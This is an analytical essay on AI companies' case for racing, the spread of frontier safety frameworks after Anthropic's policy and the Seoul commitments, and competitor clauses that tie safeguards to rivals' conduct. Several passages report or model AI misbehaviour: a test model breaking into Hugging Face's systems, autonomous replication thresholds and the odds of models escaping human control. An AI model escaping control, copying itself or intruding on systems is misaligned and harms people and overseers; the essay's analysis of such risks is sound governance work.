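Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, describes the decision to build a technology it considers dangerous as "a calculated bet". The company argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who put safety first at the frontier than to leave it to less careful ones. It used similar reasoning in 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause even if other developers did not. Altman had named Google, but Anthropic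 names no competitor, and its argument applies as long as any less careful developer remains.

In the same document, Anthropic acknowledged that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, and that many good and reasonable people disagree with its strategy.

### What the argument needs

The case for entering the race depends on three premises:

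- Someone else will build the technology if the newcomer stays out.
- The newcomer will be more careful than that other builder.
- The newcomer will take the other builder's place or make it more careful, instead of adding another source of risk.

Altman's wish for someone other than Google to "do it first" makes most sense if the first company to succeed displaces the rest. If several companies can build powerful AI within a short time of each other, being first would not stop Google from building it too.

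An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the newcomer's effect on its rivals. Suppose that one rival will build powerful AI with probability 0.9, and that its AI would carry a 10% risk of disaster. If the newcomer stays out, the total risk is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. If it enters, it will certainly build an AI, with a 5% risk of disaster that is independent of the rival's. If the rival's risk stays at 9%, the chance of avoiding both disasters is 0.95 × 0.91 = 0.8645, so the total risk rises to about 13.6%, even though the newcomer's AI carries half the risk of the rival's.

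To break even, it must lower the rival's risk, *r*, until

1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.9*r*) = 0.09,

which gives an *r* of about 4.7%. This is below the newcomer's own 5%. Even if the rival copied every precaution and became exactly as safe as the newcomer, the total would be 9.3%, slightly worse than if the newcomer had stayed out. The other way to break even is to displace the rival, by reducing the chance that it builds at all from 90% to about 42%.

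The result changes with the assumptions:

| Situation | Risk if the newcomer stays out | Risk if it enters and changes nothing else | Rival's risk at which entry breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rival, 90% likely to build | 9% | 13.6% | 4.7% |
| The same, but the newcomer's own risk is 1% | 9% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| One rival, 50% likely to build | 5% | 9.8% | 0% |
| Three rivals, each 90% likely to build | 24.6% | 28.4% | 8.3% each |

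If the rival is only 50% likely to build, entry breaks even only if the rival becomes perfectly safe, so modestly overestimating the chance that it will build can make the argument fail. A newcomer that is far safer than its rival needs to make the rival only a little safer. Influence also matters more when there are many companies, because the newcomer adds one source of risk but may reduce several. On this reasoning, Anthropic had a better case for entering in 2021 than OpenAI had in 2015, when OpenAI's founders were mainly worried about one company.

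The example leaves out several things. If both AIs would fail for the same reason, the newcomer adds less risk than the table suggests. A second builder might also prevent the concentration of power that OpenAI's founders feared. But the newcomer's arrival may make the rival hurry. If it made a single rival certain to build and raised that rival's risk to 12%, the total risk would be 16.4%. Unless a newcomer can displace its rivals or is almost perfectly safe, the argument for entry depends on a strong race to the top.

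### Whether entry sped up the field

Critics think each founding made rivals hurry. One commenter on *OpenAI email archives* argued that DeepMind had no real competitor until Musk backed OpenAI, and that he ended up "dramatically heating up the race for AGI". Another suspected that ambitious people like Musk and Altman would have found some reason to build AGI themselves, and noted that such people rarely consider joining someone else's project to improve it. Personal ambition is a plausible alternative explanation for OpenAI's founding, since it would have led to the same company as sincere worry about Google. The emails contain signs of both.

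The scaling laws and GPT-3 gave competitors both a method and a reason to hurry. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, but critics argue that its executives did not fully invest in large language models until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If they are right, Altman may have been correct that AI was coming anyway but wrong about how soon. A few extra years would have been valuable, because safety research and regulation both take time.

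Anthropic did try to avoid speeding up the race. It reports that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. This is evidence of restraint, since the company gave up the chance to launch before ChatGPT. But its rivals did not follow the example, and Anthropic began to deploy Claude once they had narrowed the gap between it and what the public could already use.

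The belief that someone else will build AI can also make that outcome more likely. OpenAI's founders entered the field because of Google, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI to compete with it. Musk started another competitor, xAI, in 2023. Each new company made it more likely that powerful AI would arrive soon and gave the next founder better grounds for thinking it inevitable. Several groups could all prefer that nobody build the technology yet, but each still enter because it expects the others to. The belief could still be correct, since Google and DeepMind were working on AI before any of these companies existed. But founders cannot treat the chance that others will build it as fixed, because their own decision affects that chance.

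In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the court records, warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to publish its work openly "may increase the risk to the world". Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment. In their replies, none of the founders addressed the wider question of whether another competitor would add to the danger.

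### What a place at the frontier offers

Both companies reply that they cannot do the most useful safety work without access to frontier models. Anthropic argued in 2023 that the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It also argued that researchers need to see how those methods change as models grow, and that if future models are very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from large models. OpenAI wrote that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, and *The Checklist*, an essay written from inside Anthropic, describes access to frontier technology as necessary for much of the company's safety research.

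This is a strong argument for giving safety researchers access to the best models, but a weaker one for starting a competing company. Anthropic answers that buying access to someone else's model is not enough, because experiments on a model's training and inner workings require a developer's own systems. But its founders already had that kind of access at OpenAI, so their case for leaving also depended on believing that research would do more good in an organisation that put safety first.

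A leading company may also have more influence. According to Anthropic, commercial success pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more say in policy and industry norms. Amodei adds that a company can influence others by example. He thinks halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. However, he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

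In the same essay, from November 2026, he admits to "a real tension" between a leading company's good influence and its tendency to speed up the field. He says that Anthropic has handled this imperfectly and made many mistakes, but that its record supports the strategy because it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds the record more mixed. He thinks Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when it is against its own interests, and that it draws other companies into a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as a race to the top. He also considers the best current safety practices badly inadequate. If he is right, the danger would remain high even if other companies copied them perfectly.

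Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz thinks this weakens the case for leading, since Anthropic could set much the same example from second place. They disagree about how much influence a company would lose by staying slightly behind and how much that would slow the others, but neither offers an estimate. Armstrong and colleagues' model implies that a close second also puts pressure on the leader. A company that wanted to avoid speeding up the race might therefore have to stay well behind, where it would have less influence and older models to study.

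## How safety frameworks spread from one company to twelve

If a careful company can improve its rivals by example, the effect should be easiest to find in safety frameworks. They are public and dated, and companies give up far less by writing one than by delaying a model. When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it hoped that other frontier companies would adopt the approach as a standard and that this might create a "race to the top". Eleven other companies had published frameworks by early 2025, but Anthropic's example was only one of their reasons.

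### From an idea to twelve documents

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, began as ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center. It had been discussing responsible scaling policies with several organisations, and it published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) a week after Anthropic's announcement. According to the paper, a good policy has thresholds, tests, safeguards, a readiness to pause, and accountability, including ways for outsiders to check that the company keeps its word and rules for changing the policy. METR also thought a company should not use a model, even internally, if it could not reliably stop the model from helping someone build a biological weapon.

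METR meant the idea to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry, since a company has to stop only if its tests find danger. This made the policies easier to spread, but it also makes adoption weaker evidence of caution, because a company that thinks catastrophe is unlikely expects to lose little by promising to stop if danger appears.

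| Date | Event | Months after the first framework |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, and METR explains the concept | 0 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework | 3 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework | 8 |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies agree at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks | 8 |
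| Summer 2024 | Naver (South Korea) and Magic (a small American developer of coding AI) publish theirs | About 10 |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere (Canada) and G42 (United Arab Emirates) publish theirs, and xAI publishes a draft | 17 |
| Early 2025 | NVIDIA publishes its Frontier AI Risk Assessment | About 17 |
| August 2025 | xAI publishes its final version | 23 |

At Seoul, each company undertook to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France, according to AGORA's archive copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments, which were voluntary. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable, explain how its safeguards would keep risk below them, and describe what it would do if a model crossed one. In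 the extreme, it would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below the thresholds. The companies also agreed to explain later changes publicly. Four more companies joined afterwards, bringing the total to twenty.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with frameworks in December 2025, the same twelve as in early 2025. The newer documents come from companies that already had a framework. Anthropic added a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. In April 2026, Meta issued an Advanced AI Scaling Framework and Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 of its framework. According to the website TensorFeed, OpenAI has written a Frontier Governance Framework for California's new law. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic's original policy has reached version 3.4, its ninth. The Future of Life Institute's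 *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine leading developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026, found no framework at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

### What the twelve frameworks share

METR compared the twelve frameworks, in the versions current in December 2025, and recorded which of nine elements each one contains. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. They differ on the other six:

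| Element | Companies that include it | Companies that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full elicitation (drawing out a model's best performance, so that tests do not underestimate it) | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

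Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks before the Seoul commitments, and all three include all nine elements. Of the nine companies that published afterwards, only Meta, G42 and Microsoft include them all. Frameworks therefore spread further than the full set of elements, and the promises most likely to cost a company money spread least. Security for model weights is an exception, since it is expensive but nearly all the companies promise it. They had a commercial reason to do so, because it protects their most valuable property from theft.

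All twelve companies had joined the Seoul commitments, which called for thresholds and for a promise to stop in the extreme case. Yet three of the frameworks have no capability thresholds, and four have no conditions for halting development. A company could therefore meet the deadline with a framework that omitted part of what it had promised to include.

### The same element with different substance

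METR also counts very different promises as the same element. OpenAI and xAI both have capability thresholds. One of OpenAI's covers models that could give someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. Under its framework, OpenAI does not deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently" reduce the risk. xAI's framework describes thresholds, metrics and procedures that the company "may utilize". The Future of Life Institute found that xAI sets numerical thresholds for biological and chemical risks but does not connect them to particular safeguards, so xAI has not committed itself to a response when a model crosses one. OpenAI's commitment is firmer, but its leaders still make the final decision and may accept the remaining risk.

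The companies do not agree on what counts as severe harm either. OpenAI defines it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI defines it as more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Cohere's framework deals mainly with malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Cohere leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because it considers research on how these dangers might arise still immature. That position is arguable, but it means the framework does little about the catastrophes that Anthropic's first policy addressed.

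Some companies also loosened their wording in later versions. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe two cases in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. xAI's draft of February 2025 committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards by attacking them. In the final version, from August 2025, xAI said only that it might share fuller versions of its publications with outside testers. The draft also set specific thresholds for cyberattack ability. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them, and the final version left them out. Google DeepMind's second version described a dangerous speed-up of AI research as, for example, twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. Its third version refers only to "historical rates", which is much harder to check. Stelling and colleagues say neither company clearly justified these changes, but add that a vaguer document doesn't prove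 that internal practice got worse.

Outsiders can't easily establish what the companies do in practice. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked several of them how much of their frameworks they had implemented. Anthropic and xAI reported that they had implemented most of theirs, OpenAI said its work was still in progress, and the status at Google DeepMind and Meta was unclear. xAI's answer deserves some doubt, because the company had released Grok 4 without a model card after promising to share test results.

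### How graders rate the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI also gave the most detailed grades, scoring the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries with decades of practice, such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. They deliberately chose a demanding standard, so the low totals are less informative than the differences between companies.

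They also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion. It would get 51%, almost three times the median. This is close to a direct test of the race to the top, because a company could raise its score a great deal just by copying what others have already published. The gap is widest in governance, where the best existing practices would earn 75% and the median is 20%.

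Several of these practices have hardly spread at all:

- Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior person who must approve relevant training and release decisions. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for having an executive of this kind.
- G42 has a management committee for AI risk. Ten companies scored zero for this, and Meta received partial credit.
- OpenAI and Naver describe board-level oversight of AI risk in detail. Nine companies scored 10% or less.
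- Anthropic lets staff report breaches anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. Eight companies scored 10% or less for encouraging staff to speak up.

These practices need no scientific breakthrough, and a company of this size could easily afford them. But they give someone other than the chief executive a way to object to a release, which may be why rivals have not copied them. Stelling and colleagues graded only the frameworks, so some companies may have similar arrangements that they describe elsewhere.

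Influence runs in both directions between the leading companies and the rest. On 24 of the 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI scored best. Smaller developers may have good ideas that the leaders have ignored. They may also find it easier to make ambitious promises because their models are less likely to reach a dangerous level.

The grades have two other weaknesses. They measure whether a framework mentions a process, not whether the process is good, so a company could set its thresholds far too high and still score well. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%, as the paper discloses.

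In 2026, seven experts grading frameworks for the Future of Life Institute also put Anthropic first (B−) and OpenAI second (C+), followed by Google DeepMind (C), Meta (C−) and xAI (D). Stelling and colleagues had placed Meta one point above Google DeepMind because Meta describes specific ways its models could lead to disaster, while Google DeepMind's wording leaves more to its discretion. The ranking in the middle therefore depends on what the grader values, but the two companies that published first scored highest in both assessments.

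### Rivals, advocates and governments

OpenAI is the strongest candidate for direct imitation, since it published its framework three months after Anthropic, a close competitor. But a week after Anthropic's announcement, METR already expected more than one developer to adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Politicians were also interested in responsible scaling, and METR's post cites statements about it by Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, and by a Californian state senator. Amodei had worked on Anthropic's policy for three months, so OpenAI may either have written its framework quickly in response or have started before it saw Anthropic's.

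Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the broader framework that "inspired our approach". If METR's advocacy also reached OpenAI, the two companies may have drawn on the same source, and OpenAI's framework would have appeared eventually without Anthropic. Anthropic could still have made OpenAI's decision easier by showing that a company could publish such a policy and keep selling its products. It had assured customers that the policy would not change current uses of Claude or disrupt access to it.

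Google DeepMind's reasons are less clear because it published its framework only days before Google joined the Seoul commitments. Google may have been following Anthropic and OpenAI, but it also had a good reason to prepare a framework before promising one to governments.

Magic is a better example of voluntary adoption. It was not among the sixteen companies at Seoul, and it had published its policy by September 2024, when it was still not on the list of signatories. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page shows no new signatories until February 2025. However, Magic's policy covers "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability of an AI system to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new problems. METR used the same term for one of its main research subjects in 2023. This suggests that METR's ideas reached Magic, either directly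 or through another company's policy, so even in this case it is hard to separate the influence of competitors from that of advocates.

The Seoul deadline best explains most of the others. Seven of the original sixteen signatories had no framework when they signed and published one later: Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. All except Naver published in the first half of February 2025, just as their promise fell due around the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February. If these six companies, based in three countries, had mainly been responding to Anthropic, their dates should be spread over the previous seventeen months.

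These companies borrowed from earlier frameworks. Google DeepMind's framework uses the term "Critical Capability Levels", and Amazon's later one uses "Critical Capability Thresholds". Anthropic and G42 both plan to consult outside experts on their assessments of capabilities and safeguards, though G42 added "as deemed appropriate". Advocates also helped. SaferAI worked on G42's text, and METR publishes sample frameworks and advises companies that want to write one. The borrowing shows how the later companies wrote their frameworks but not why, since a company that publishes because of a deadline would also look for a model to follow.

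Anthropic may have had a larger influence through governments. The Seoul commitments contain the main parts of METR's concept: thresholds, safeguards, a promise to stop and some accountability. By May 2024 officials could point to published examples from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so a company could hardly claim that writing a framework was impossible. Amodei had presented the frameworks to governments as prototypes for regulation six months earlier. He calls this channel better-informed public oversight, and it does not require any rival to lose recruits or customers. It supports the claim that a careful company can raise standards, but gives little support to the idea that market forces raised them. Without Anthropic, METR might have found another company to go first.

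Laws matter more for the later frameworks. California's law took effect in January 2026 and applies to about five to eight companies, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Brookings names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, all of which had published frameworks before the law passed. But the EU's AI Act was already in force by February 2025, and officials were drafting a code of practice that would call for frameworks, so some companies may have expected a legal duty.

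Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework shows the effect of the law. It defines large-scale harm as more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion in damage, the same figures that California's statute uses. When companies chose their own definitions, xAI used a figure of a hundred deaths and OpenAI used thousands. The new document also has thresholds for harmful manipulation, a risk that Google DeepMind's framework already covered. A legal requirement explains this addition more simply than imitation does, because Anthropic put the thresholds in the document it wrote for compliance, and the EU's code asks companies to assess that risk.

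### The companies that published nothing

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that joined the Seoul commitments and have not published a framework: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI in China, Mistral in France, Inflection AI in the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. IBM has summarised its existing AI governance but has not published a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. The other twelve of the twenty signatories have the kind of document they promised, including ten of the original sixteen. xAI had only a draft at the deadline and finished it six months later.

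The sources disagree about whether Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, has published a safety framework. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute recorded its framework as published and partly in force. METR lists Zhipu among the companies that have not published one, as do Stelling and colleagues, and the Institute's 2026 report also found none. The 2025 entry probably reflects what the company said about itself. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked about its related plan for keeping AGI under control, Zhipu replied that it had an internal plan but preferred not to release it because its models had not reached that level.

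Other companies could make a similar excuse about frameworks. The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced systems, and several of the missing companies were some way behind. But these companies had agreed to publish frameworks, with no exception for those that were behind, and Cohere and Naver published theirs although neither was a leader.

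Seeing other companies publish frameworks does not seem to be enough to make a company publish its own. Every company with a framework had joined the Seoul commitments by early 2025. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba never joined and have not published one. Three other Chinese developers, Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax, made the same promise as Meta and Microsoft but have not published one either. American and European customers and recruits may have less influence on Chinese companies, but this cannot explain why Mistral, which sells to European businesses, still had no framework sixteen months after the deadline.

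Copying was also slow. Meta took seventeen months to publish its first framework, while competing directly with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A company that ignores its rivals' example can keep releasing models, and neither the race to the top nor the Seoul commitments gave those rivals a way to stop it.

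## Safety frameworks that depend on what rivals do

A company's safety framework does not bind its rivals, so the company has to decide what to do if one of them releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. Several companies have added a competitor clause, which makes their own safeguards depend on what rivals have done. OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, is the most detailed.

### OpenAI's clause and its conditions

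When OpenAI announced the second version of its framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The first version, from December 2023, had no such clause. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause a day after the announcement.

The full text, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers models with "High" or "Critical" capability. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human help. If a rival has such a model and lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area, on four conditions:

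- It has rigorously confirmed what the rival has done.
- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI says it included the last condition "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Its reason for the clause as a whole is that a rival's poorly protected model raises the risk to the world and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce that risk.

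The conditions are stricter than the announcement's opening line suggests, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. It also gives no figure for a "meaningful" increase. The trigger is broader in the full text, where it applies once a rival has developed a dangerous model, even if the rival has not released it.

Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions in a less visible way. Before OpenAI releases a High model, its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own leaders, assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient. The group must consider the risk from other companies' models, using public evidence about their safeguards. None of the four conditions applies to this assessment. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, including any decisive factors, but it may summarise or redact the account.

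The clause did not reduce OpenAI's costs when the company wrote it. OpenAI reported at the time that even without safeguards, its best models could not yet pose severe biological or cyber risks, though it expected this to change soon. The company therefore gave itself a way to relax its safeguards just before they were likely to become expensive. That timing is consistent with competitive pressure, but also with ordinary planning for a situation OpenAI had not previously addressed.

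### Whether OpenAI has used it

OpenAI is not known to have announced any use of the clause. Since it promised to announce any use, this is fairly good evidence that it has not formally used it. It is weaker evidence about whether rivals' conduct has affected the Safety Advisory Group's assessments, since the group could consider that conduct without a separate announcement.

The clause's future is uncertain. In July 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that outside organisations were to take part in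 the revision. Neither article mentions the competitor clause.

In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026, but still linked to the April 2025 announcement. At the end of September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was "working on a framework" for the safety documents it wanted to require before training runs continue. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes new safety reviews at each stage from training to release. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten Preparedness Framework by early December, so the clause probably still stands.

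OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law. The framework's rules for accepting risk make no allowance for rivals with weaker safeguards. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further protection. This may limit how far the company could go under the competitor clause, although OpenAI judges what risk is acceptable.

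OpenAI said that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in 2026, even though this put it at a competitive disadvantage and it did not know whether other companies applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The security incidents are a likely reason for the decision, so the pause does not show how OpenAI would respond to a careless rival if no such incidents had occurred.

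### Why the baseline decides the answer

Competitor clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a stated baseline. Companies use it because the total risk of a rare catastrophe is very hard to measure, while a comparison is often possible. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the London research non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), calls the method generally sensible but raises concerns about the choice of baseline. The baseline could be what people can do without AI, the tools of an earlier year, the company's own previous model or a competitor's model.

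An example with invented numbers shows how much this choice matters. Two companies have equally capable models with weak safeguards. The yearly chance of a serious biological attack is 1% if neither releases its model, 1.5% if one does and 1.6% if both do.

| Baseline | Chance of an attack at the baseline | Chance after the second release | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: a world without either model | 1% | 1.6% | 0.6 points |
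| Moving: the market as it stands | 1.5% | 1.6% | 0.1 points |

The second company can describe its model as nearly harmless if it measures risk against the moving baseline. Once both models are out, the first company can make the same argument by pointing to the second company's model. The two companies would then acknowledge a total of 0.2 points of added risk, although their releases added 0.6.

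Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the same cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some legal systems would still hold every mine liable. Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face similar claims. A company that introduced a safeguard and later weakened it would be especially vulnerable, because it could hardly argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

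Fixed baselines avoid the difficulty, and several frameworks contain them. OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline in its threshold for biological and chemical weapons and a 2024 baseline for AI that speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind compares some risks with those in a world without generative AI, as METR's collection of excerpts shows. OpenAI's fixed baselines determine when a model needs stronger safeguards, but rivals' behaviour can still affect how strong those safeguards must be.

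Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 explicitly rejected the moving baseline. The company could place a model at a lower safety level if society's defences improved or dangerous information became more widely available, but it could not take into account the effects of other companies' language models. This exclusion was meant to avoid a "race to the bottom". A catastrophic risk from other companies' models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose one. The only exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments.

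### Six companies' versions

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this narrow exception with a general competitor clause. By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with frameworks (the twelve companies already described and Shanghai AI Lab) compared the risk from their models with the risk from competitors' models, explicitly or by implication. The table summarises the passages that Williams and colleagues quote.

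| Company | Date introduced | What a rival's model can change | Promises attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | The safeguards Anthropic requires | Acknowledge the overall level of risk and urge the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | At first, whether it follows its own protocols; since September 2025, its security level | None quoted |
| Meta | February 2025 | Whether a model counts as a critical risk | None quoted |
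| Microsoft | February 2025 | How dangerous Microsoft considers a model | None quoted |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Possibly whether a model crosses a threshold | None quoted |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | The safeguards OpenAI requires in one area | Confirm, announce and stay more protective than the rival |

Anthropic's clause was looser than OpenAI's because Anthropic could act when a rival was merely "on track to imminently pass" a threshold, and it did not promise to stay safer than that rival. But only Anthropic promised to press for regulation that would reduce the risk from everyone's models. It changed its commitments about competitors again in the third version of its policy, in 2026.

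Meta's framework has the most permissive wording. It treats a model as a critical risk only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies offered equally dangerous models, the catastrophe could happen with either one alone, so on a literal reading neither model would be critical. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test.

Microsoft and Amazon mention rivals less directly. Microsoft considers what a model adds beyond available tools, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Amazon compares its models with public research and "existing tools, such as internet search". It is unclear from the wording whether those tools include competitors' models.

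Five companies introduced comparisons of this kind within six months of Anthropic's change. OpenAI knew about Anthropic's revised policy, since it noted that two of its own new internal reports paralleled it. OpenAI may have taken its competitor clause from that policy, or the two companies may have arrived at the clause independently because they faced the same problem. If OpenAI did copy the clause, Anthropic, a careful company, helped to spread a weaker commitment. In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind deleted its most explicit statement that its precautions might depend on what others did.

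Anthropic and OpenAI justify these clauses by arguing that strict safeguards may achieve little when a rival has none. None of the frameworks lists fear of losing customers or falling behind as a reason. Williams and colleagues suspect that the time and money safeguards take are also a reason. They also note that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, which gives companies a reason not to use the clauses.

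### When a strict safeguard achieves little

The companies' argument is easiest to accept for deliberate misuse. If a terrorist can already download a model that explains how to make a weapon, another company may bear the cost of safeguards against explaining it without making anyone safer. Biosecurity researchers sometimes argue similarly that when several laboratories already work with a virus, one more adds relatively little risk, but those laboratories work under strict government oversight.

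Even for models of equal capability, the argument holds only under further conditions. Williams and colleagues list three for misuse:

- Attackers know about the rival's model. If few people realise what it can do, weakening the safeguards on a famous model may introduce them to a capability they would otherwise have missed.
- Switching is easy. An open-weight model may need expensive hardware and technical skill, while an attacker may already have an account with the better-known company.
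- The two models are no more useful together than either is alone. This is the least likely to hold, because models have different strengths and an attacker can give each the part of a task it does best.

The argument is much weaker for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it. A second company that drops its precautions puts its own users at risk, and the first company's carelessness does not reduce that risk.

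It is weaker still for AI that escapes human control. If one company's model has a 1% chance of escaping and a second company adds a model with an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one escapes rises to 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. The second model almost doubles the risk, and the increase could be larger if escaped models helped each other.

A company also has to establish that the conditions hold, which means determining how capable the rival's model is, whether the rival's safeguards are weaker, and whether relaxing its own would add much risk. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards because it could not yet tell whether its own model had crossed the relevant threshold. It would have known far less about a competitor's model. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and different methods can give equal protection, so a rival may look more careless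 than it is. A company that wants to release quickly also has a motive to conclude that its competitors are careless.

OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation is a sensible response to these problems, but the company does not explain how it would obtain that confirmation. It says it paused training without knowing other companies' standards, which suggests that confirmation would be difficult.

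### How small steps add up

Safety standards could fall even if every company measured risk accurately. Williams and colleagues describe a sudden fall, in which one company abandons its safeguards and the others quickly follow, and a gradual one, in which each company accepts a small increase in risk that seems harmless by itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has called the gradual fall "risk creep".

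Suppose companies' safety frameworks allow each new model to be 10% riskier than the riskiest model already on the market. If every model uses the full allowance, the first has 1.1 times the starting risk, the second 1.21 times, and the tenth about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰). Companies can therefore reach, in ten small steps, a level of risk they would never have accepted in one. If five companies each release two models a year, this takes one year.

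The process works like a ratchet because each riskier release raises the level of risk against which the next is compared, and a safer release does not lower it. A fixed baseline stops the ratchet. If no model may be more than 50% riskier than the starting level, the fourth release, at 1.46 times the original risk, is allowed, but the fifth, at 1.61 times, is not.

OpenAI promises to remain more protective than the rival, so it can't drive the ratchet itself, but it can still follow a company that does. If OpenAI always kept its risk 5% below the riskiest model's, its risk would be almost 2.5 times the original level after ten steps of the ratchet. OpenAI also requires that overall risk not rise meaningfully, but this would prevent the increase only if OpenAI added up the changes over time instead of judging each one separately. The ratchet is an illustration with an assumed step size, and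 there is no confirmed case of a company lowering its safeguards under a competitor clause.

### What could limit the danger

Williams and colleagues conclude for now that nobody should accept comparisons with competitors as best practice without much more analysis and public debate. They propose no safeguards of their own in the brief, and planned to consider what companies and governments could do in later briefs.

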